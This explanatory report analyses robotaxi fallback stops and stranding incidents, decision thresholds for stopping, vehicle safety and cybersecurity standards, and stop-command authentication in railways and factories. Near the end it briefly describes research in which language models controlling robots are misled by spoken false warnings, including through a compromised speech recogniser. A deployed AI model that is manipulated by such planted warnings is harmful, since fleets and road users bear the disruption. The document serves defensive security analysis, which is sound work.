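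Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. Its product director told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the cause of the backlog, which should help more than hiring a few more assistants. But a message that changes the behaviour of every car in a region needs strong protection against forgery.

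### A lost connection in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, including the city's ring roads. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the number as 100 or more.

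Other drivers rear-ended some of the cars, though police reported no injuries. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived, because neither the emergency button nor the telephone in the car brought help. Another saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in about five minutes, waited ten, then called customer service, opened the door and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

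The police's preliminary finding was a system failure, and Baidu has not published a detailed cause or a list of repairs. The lost-connection explanation is therefore unconfirmed, but it is plausible and fits the passenger's account, in which customer service blamed a network fault.

The cars stood in the road for hours, but Baidu suspended the service throughout the city the next day and did not resume it until August, about four months later, and then only in outlying districts. Even without another fault, the fleet's availability in Wuhan could be at most about 67 percent over a 12-month period that includes the suspension. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities also suspended their authorisations for robotaxis for several months, so recovery time after a large stall can depend more on regulators than on how long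 it takes to clear the vehicles.

A draft national standard, completed in June, addresses the apparent cause. It requires the on-board system to handle the situation by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Taxis that can reach the roadside without a connection would end up badly parked there instead of blocking the ring road.

### The fireworks gridlock of July 2026

More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in the traffic afterwards, mainly in the Presidio, which has few roads in or out. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes a witness who saw about 20 of them stuck. Waymo mentioned only "several" vehicles. Many people also lost mobile phone service.

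Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicles, told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help. He estimated that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

Some cars stood in traffic for so long that their batteries ran out, and crews had to tow them. Waymo confirmed this but did not say how many. A flat battery lengthens recovery because a remote assistant can release a waiting car in seconds but can do nothing for one without power. The tow truck then has to get through traffic that the stranded cars are making worse.

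It is unclear how much of the gridlock the cars caused. Barmann (2026) reports in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that a line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, an important connection in the Presidio. Uber told the city that by 9 p.m. two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less, twice the share during a busy air show the previous October. But Uber competes with Waymo, and its figures don't show what caused the slowdown. The bridge was also closed, and more people had come by car than the city expected. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

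SFCTA's *Executive Director's Report* (2026) summarises a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie noted that Waymo's cars obstructed traffic even though the city had coordinated with the company in advance. Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides, which let emergency workers move a car, "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). He asked the state to require a working override and proof that a fleet can handle a large incident. Waymo promised to apply what it learned but did not announce a specific fix. Its new message about power cuts would have helped little here, because the cars were stuck in traffic rather than at traffic lights that had lost power.

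### Shutting down the fleet as a precaution

An operator can respond to a few stuck cars by withdrawing the rest. In November 2026, several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets. The company temporarily paused its service in the city (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In May it had suspended all motorway trips because of trouble in construction zones (Barmann).

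Such a pause is a fallback for the whole fleet. It is often the right decision, since cars in a depot cannot block a flooded street. But an attacker who stopped a few cars in prominent places might provoke the company or a regulator into withdrawing hundreds. The San Francisco activists' cones removed less than half a percent of an hour's service, while a citywide pause removes all of it. Nobody is known to have tried to provoke a pause this way. An operator could make such an attack harder by pausing service only in the affected streets, if it can tell quickly that the problem is local.

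People could also make a fleet unavailable by ordering many cars to one street and never getting in. This doesn't trigger a fallback, because the cars are operating normally while they wait for passengers. The operator can cancel the bookings and send the cars away without a rescue crew. It can also refuse suspicious orders, for instance by limiting how many cars it sends to the same place.

### Ambulances, fire engines and buses

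The availability formula counts only the operator's loss. A stopped car also delays everyone behind it, and the best official figures on this come from the December power cut. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, identify 42 incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several vehicles.

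Fire department records contain three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with its work:

- At 2:20 p.m. the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo in the way and had to move it so that other units could get in.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:40 p.m. a Waymo completely blocked Grant Avenue while a fire engine was trying to reach a fire. The city had already sent two messages telling operators to avoid the area.

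The first case occurred well before the backlog of requests, so faster remote assistance might not have prevented it. In the third case, a dispatcher called Waymo's emergency line at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026).

Dispatchers called that line 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. During the same emergency, the city's 911 centre was handling about 40 percent more calls than on an average day. The line for reporting blocked roads was as overloaded as the remote assistants, for the same reason.

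Firefighters who meet a stopped car first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the company cannot move the car, its staff can release it for a firefighter to drive. SFMTA recorded at least four cases in which emergency workers moved cars that night, while Waymo mentioned two in its filing. Moving cars this way shortens the company's recovery time but takes firefighters away from other work. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on firefighters too much.

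Stopped Waymos also blocked seven vehicles of Muni, the city's public transport service, and delayed one of them by 41 minutes. If that vehicle carried 40 people, one stopped taxi delayed its passengers by a combined 27 hours. On 4 July the cars also trapped Muni shuttles, according to the mayor's letter, which KQED quotes.

SFMTA believes its figures are far too low, because drivers and dispatchers were too busy to file reports. It also accepts that it can't always separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo's own records would help with both problems. The agency wants the number, duration and location of all such stops to be public, so that cities can plan for emergencies. Waymo released its December totals voluntarily but still treats the detailed records as confidential. Publishing exact locations would also help an attacker find the streets where a stopped car does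 the most damage, which is a reason to share locations only with emergency planners and publish just the totals and durations.

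## Weighing a safety stop against staying in service

The harms of a needless stop include delaying an ambulance or blocking a bus. A designer has to weigh them against the harm of driving into a hazard that turns out to be real.

### When stopping is the better bet

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given everything the vehicle has detected. H is the harm of continuing into a real hazard, and D is the cost of a needless stop. Continuing has an expected cost of p × H. Stopping costs D only if there was no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Stopping is better when

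p × H > (1 − p) × D, that is, when p > D / (H + D).

With H = 1,000 and D = 1, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 percent. If an attacker faked 99 of every 100 alarms, p would be 1 percent, still about ten times the threshold. Over 100 such alarms, a car that always stops loses 99 units to the false alarms, while a car that never stops loses 1,000 to the real one.

The answer changes if stopping is dangerous. A train may hit a car that stops on a rail crossing, so let D be 50 there. The threshold rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8 percent, and an alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real no longer justifies stopping there. As a third option, the car can clear the crossing and stop on the far side. Suppose that a fifth of the harm happens during this delay if the hazard is real, and that D is the usual 1 for a stop beyond the crossing. The table gives the expected loss for each choice.

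| Chance that the hazard is real | Stop on the crossing | Drive on | Clear the crossing, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 45 | 100 | 20.9 |
| 30% | 35 | 300 | 60.7 |

Clearing the crossing first is best until p reaches about 20 percent. Above that, the car should brake at once, even on the rails.

These values are invented, and nobody has agreed on real ones. D is easy to underestimate because strangers bear much of it. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who sat behind two Waymos at an intersection for 50 minutes before she called the police. The formula also assumes that a stop does no harm when the hazard is real. If D applies either way, the threshold becomes D/H, which is only slightly higher (5 percent instead of 4.8 percent for the crossing).

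The probability p depends on how often an attacker produces the same evidence as a real hazard. If real alarms occur at rate r and false ones at rate f, then p = r / (r + f), and the rule is to stop unless false alarms outnumber real ones by more than H to D. In the first example, that ratio is 1,000 to one.

### How correct stops add up to a loss

An attacker who fakes 999 alarms for every real one therefore causes 999 needless stops, even though the car was right to stop each time. The rule gives the response with the lowest expected loss once an alarm has occurred. It treats the number of alarms as fixed, but the attacker controls that number.

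The roughly 30 episodes in Denver illustrate this. Whenever someone fences in a car with cones and a parked Corolla, staying put is the right choice.

Raising the threshold would help little, because the car would have to ignore real hazards along with fake ones. The operator can do more by making attacks harder or riskier, for example through the law, or by reducing D. Reducing D also makes the vehicle safer, because it can then stop for weaker signs of danger. If faster recovery cuts D from 1 to 0.1, the total loss from the 999 stops falls from 999 units to about 100, and the threshold falls to 0.01 percent.

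D also varies with the state of the fleet. One more stranded car does little harm when recovery crews are idle and a lot when they already have a queue. It is still safer to leave the driving threshold alone and pay for more crews. If the driving software made cars stop less readily when crews were busy, an attacker could make every car in the city less cautious by overloading the crews.

### Cars that should have stopped

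Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should have, even though forced fallbacks make caution look like the problem. In November 2026, a Waymo on the I-280 motorway near San Francisco tried to get past a police traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back while workers clear debris or a crash ahead. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and the officers closed the gap. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that it drove briefly onto the shoulder.

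The headline *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) overstates what happened, since the car ended up back in line with everyone else. The date is also uncertain. Potter gives Friday 6 November, while *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) gives the following Tuesday, which fits Rivers' account better. Nobody was hurt, but H is very large in this situation because people may be working on foot on a road they believe is empty.

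California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways, saying its vehicles' repeated entry into active construction zones was an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped motorway trips nationwide and filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles.

The first recall concerns cars entering closed motorway lanes. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce such entries. The three cars on 9 November still drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November.

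The second recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

A few cones can trap a Waymo on a street in Denver, while a row of cones failed to keep other Waymos out of a construction zone. This is strong evidence that a car can be too cautious in one place and not cautious enough in another, even with the same object in front of it, and that caution is therefore not a single setting its maker can adjust.

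Earlier recalls help explain the boldness. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, covers motorway construction zones. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards, or both. In the rule, failing to recognise the zone makes p too low, and giving too much priority to other hazards makes D too high, because staying out of the closed lane appears more dangerous than it is.

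The clearest case of a car putting traffic flow before a required stop involves school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly determined that they were blocking it, and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. It fixed the fault by making the cars prioritize staying stopped over getting out of the way.

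The feature addressed a real complaint, since San Francisco's transport agency has reported that stopped Waymos block its buses. But Waymo's fix for the school-bus violations may not have been enough. Claims Journal reports that federal regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### What the standards require

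ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Its 2018 edition defines a safe state as a way of operating without unreasonable risk after a failure. The standard allows for a period of emergency operation before the vehicle reaches that state, and its guidance covers functions whose loss is itself dangerous. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it.

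Hazards can also arise without any fault, and ISO 21448 (2022) covers these. A typical example is a car that brakes hard on a motorway because its sensors and software, though not faulty, misidentify something harmless as an obstacle. The standard includes weaknesses in the intended design and misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. It excludes deliberate abuse of a feature, and it addresses injury rather than lost service.

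ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers a wider range of harm. Engineers assess how an attack would affect road users in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and rate each impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible. Its guidance treats the loss of a core vehicle function as a severe operational impact and gives a vehicle that doesn't work as an example. A loss of service can therefore receive the highest rating even if nobody is at risk of injury. The categories concern road users, so an operator that wants to count its own lost fares has to add another category.

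UN Regulation 155, which is legally binding in the countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Its annex lists denial of service as a threat and calls for measures to detect such attacks and recover from them. But the attacks it describes come through communication channels, such as a flood of useless data, whereas a traffic cone can trigger a stop without sending any data.

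Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a driver remains ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 m. Stopping from 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, takes about nine seconds and 163 m. Gentle braking gives the drivers behind time to react, but the car may still stop in a live lane.

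Neither regulation was written for a car that never needs a driver. A new regulation on automated driving systems covers such cars, and is numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it in June 2026. It was not yet in force in early December, but a UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News. Countries that belong to the underlying agreement can still opt out under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July.

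The United States does not belong to that agreement, but it helped draft a parallel global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited public comments on that regulation. A June amendment to the text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), covers how a system responds to failures, whether through a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or switching off automated driving.

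Regulation 185 relies less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and on monitoring once vehicles are in use. The European Union's existing rules for fully automated vehicles also require evidence that the system poses no unreasonable safety risk to its occupants or other road users. This approach lets makers decide how and where a vehicle stops. The UN calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the regulation does not prescribe where the vehicle should stop. The vehicle might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

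SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) says that a system leaving its operating conditions must at least aim for a safe and legal place. But another proposal, SAE's *ADS* (2026), says the regulatory text neither requires a report when a vehicle completes its stop in an unsafe location nor defines an unsafe location. If that reading is right, an attacker could make cars stop in unsafe places without triggering a report on that ground.

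### Where safety and security analyses disagree

Safety and security analyses can rate the same stop very differently. Suppose a spoofed signal makes an empty robotaxi stop on a quiet street. A safety engineer following ISO 26262 sees a vehicle in its safe state and no one at risk of injury, so the standard requires no special safety measures. A security engineer following ISO/SAE 21434 sees a severe operational impact. If the attack is also easy to carry out, it receives the highest risk value in that standard's example matrix, 5 out of 5.

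Safety and security engineers can also disagree about whether a vehicle should obey a stop command it cannot verify. Safety engineers want it to obey because they worry most about the vehicle ignoring a genuine command, while security engineers want it to reject the command because it might be forged.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each side estimates likelihood. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Engineers can measure the rate of random failures and plan for it. A sensor fault that stops a car once in 100,000 hours may be acceptable, but not if someone learns to cause it once an hour.

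Some attacks arguably fall outside both analyses. When cardboard boxes beside the lane make a car wait indefinitely, nothing has malfunctioned, nobody is hurt and no one has touched the electronics. A maker could follow every standard here and never examine this case. The simplest remedy is for both teams to evaluate the same list of stops, using the same values for H and D, before either approves the design.

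### What each remedy gives up

Confirming an alarm before stopping is the most obvious way to avoid needless stops. Suppose a check recognises 90 percent of false alarms and wrongly dismisses 1 percent of real hazards. With H = 1,000, D = 1 and a 1 percent chance that the alarm is real, stopping at once has an expected loss of 0.99. Checking first reduces this to 0.2 if the check is instant. If the check instead dismissed 10 percent of real hazards, the expected loss would be 1.1, and stopping at once would be better.

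Checks also take time. In this example, checking is worthwhile only if waiting adds less than about 8 percent to the harm of a real hazard. At 50 km/h a car covers 7 m in half a second, so there is time to check an object 80 m ahead but not a child who runs out at 10 m. The check also has to separate real alarms from false ones. A second sensor can sometimes do this, but when Steinberg and Gal told language models to be more sceptical of spoken warnings, the models responded less to real hazards too.

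Slowing down before deciding whether to stop gives the car more time to check whether the hazard is real. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 m from 30 km/h. Waymo's June 2026 remedy for construction zones partly uses this approach. The car slows down when it detects that it may be in one, and remote assistants can do more to help. The attacker still causes a delay, though a much shorter one than a full stop would, and a slow car on a fast road endangers the traffic behind it.

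Slowing may also replace a stop that the car needed to make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymos that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. A designer who chooses slowing should therefore set a distance at which the car stops if the doubt remains.

Stopping in a better place reduces D directly, as at the rail crossing. It also makes an attack less disruptive because the attacker no longer chooses exactly where the car stops. However, a vehicle with a possible fault has to keep moving to get there. Driving 200 m to a lay-by at 30 km/h takes 24 seconds, which is acceptable with a failed rear camera but not with failing brakes.

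In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Moving out of traffic is normally sensible after a minor collision, but the software had not detected that she was underneath. A car should stay where it is after any impact with a person, however much traffic it blocks.

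Restarting vehicles remotely makes stops much shorter, though it does not prevent them. With 1.02 stops an hour, cutting the recovery time from 15 minutes to one raises availability from 80 to 98 percent. However, nobody inspects the vehicle on site before it restarts. A remote assistant may not see a person lying beside a wheel or a cable caught under the car, and a sensor can pass its self-test while mud covers part of its view. Remote restarts therefore suit stops with a known and harmless cause. They also need strong protection against forged commands, which would make a vehicle move.

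Limiting repeated triggers sounds attractive after the twentieth false alarm. But if n alarms in a row have been false and nothing else is known, a standard estimate called Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is real at

1 / (n + 2).

After 30 false alarms in a row, the chance that the next alarm is real is still about 3 percent, 30 times the 0.1 percent threshold for ignoring it. The car would need about 1,000 false alarms in a row to reach that threshold. An attacker who wanted a crash could also use false alarms to teach the car to ignore a real hazard. The operator can make better use of the count when deciding whether to send other cars around that street, randomise their routes or call the police, and every car can still stop for the next alarm.

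Redundancy lets a vehicle that has lost a component continue at least as far as a safe place. It adds expense, weight and power consumption, and its benefit is easy to overestimate. If each of two sensors is out of action for one hour in 10,000 and the faults are independent, both will be out together for only one hour in 100 million. That figure doesn't apply if an attacker can blind both at once. A camera and a radar are harder to disable together than two identical cameras, which smoke can blind at the same time. Software that identifies the attacked sensor and continues without it also needs different types of sensor.

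### Stop commands on railways

Railways illustrate why engineers have often left out authentication, the check that a message comes from someone entitled to send it, even though it seems an obvious defence against false stop commands.

Polish trains have a radio-stop function. When a driver or dispatcher sees a danger, they send a short series of tones, and every train in range brakes automatically. The trains cannot verify who sent the signal. In August 2023, someone abused this to stop about 20 trains near Szczecin, in north-west Poland. Some of the broadcasts also included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. More false signals followed elsewhere that weekend, and police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer. Nobody was injured, and trains were running again within hours.

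The radio stop signal was easy to send because its designers feared a collision far more than a delay. When two trains are approaching each other on the same track, any check that might reject a genuine warning is dangerous. Suppose that a railway sends 100 genuine stop signals a year, that an outdated or missing key blocks one in 1,000 of them, and that H, the harm from missing a genuine signal, is 1,000 times D, the harm from a needless stop. The blocked signals then do as much harm in an average year as 100 needless stops, so authentication is worthwhile only if it prevents more than that. If keys fail only one time in 10,000, it has to prevent more than ten. Analogue radios made secure keys impractical, and for decades there were few false signals to prevent. Digital railway radio now makes it possible to control who can send an emergency call.

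A similar weakness in American freight trains became public in July 2025. Many of these trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports the air pressure in the brakes and can apply them from the rear on the driver's command. This lets the driver brake the back of the train even when a blockage in the brake pipe prevents control from the front. After several runaway trains in the 1990s, federal regulators made these two-way devices compulsory on many trains.

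The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the radio link between the locomotive and the device at the rear of the train relies on a checksum, a number that can be used to detect accidental errors in a message but not to verify who sent it. Someone with suitable radio equipment could therefore forge a brake command. The agency said this might stop a train suddenly or make its brakes fail, but it knew of no such attack. Neil Smith, a security researcher, first reported the problem in 2012, and the railways have only recently begun planning a replacement.

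A needless stop is more serious here than in the Polish case because sudden braking can derail a long freight train. This raises D, which makes authentication easier to justify. The main obstacle is that railways exchange locomotives and wagons, so tens of thousands of devices need compatible radios and keys. A robotaxi maker that owns its whole fleet can't cite this obstacle to justify leaving its radio commands unprotected.

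### Emergency stops on industrial machines

Factories have also kept machines easy to stop. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to work at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. Anyone within reach of the red button can press it without a password. Once pressed, the button stays in until someone releases it by hand, and releasing it must not by itself restart the machine.

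This arrangement withstands abuse because the button is inside a workplace. Few strangers can reach it, colleagues may see who pressed it, and its position shows where the stop was triggered. A supervisor can walk over, check that nobody is inside the machine and reset it. A robotaxi's operator has none of these advantages on a public street, which is a reason to be careful about copying the factory rule.

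Radio remote controls remove some of the protection even in industry. In 2019, researchers at the security company Trend Micro showed that outsiders could forge or replay commands to cranes and other machines from several makers. An attacker could keep a machine out of use by repeating the emergency stop command. Authentication can prevent this kind of forgery but not jamming. A crane has to stop when it loses contact with its operator, so anyone who jams the radio signal can stop it. The same applies to a robotaxi that halts whenever it loses its connection, as Baidu's cars apparently did in Wuhan.

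A sensible compromise is to treat each command according to the harm it could do if false. A command to start, move or release the brakes should always need authentication. A vehicle can accept a local command to stop from anyone if it can recover quickly. It might also stop fully for a verified command but, if there is time, respond to an unverified one by only slowing down and looking around.

Commands to a whole fleet need stricter treatment. Suppose a message reports a hazard that threatens one car, with H = 1,000, but would stop all 4,488 Waymos, with each stop counted as a loss of 1. The threshold is 4,488/5,488, so the operator should be at least 82 percent sure the hazard is real before sending the message. If the hazard threatened every car, H would grow in proportion and the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent. Shared services carry a similar risk. Steinberg and Gal consider a compromised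 online speech recogniser the most scalable way to attack robots with false warnings, because one recogniser may serve an entire fleet.

A car cannot verify a hand signal cryptographically. Hogan asks what a Waymo should do if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves it through a red light. The car should require strong evidence before it obeys, such as a patrol car at the junction or confirmation from a remote assistant. If the same person holds up a hand to stop it, the car should stop, and it should keep waiting if a passing lorry hides that person from view. Anyone in a reflective jacket could then delay a robotaxi for a while, as they could a human driver.
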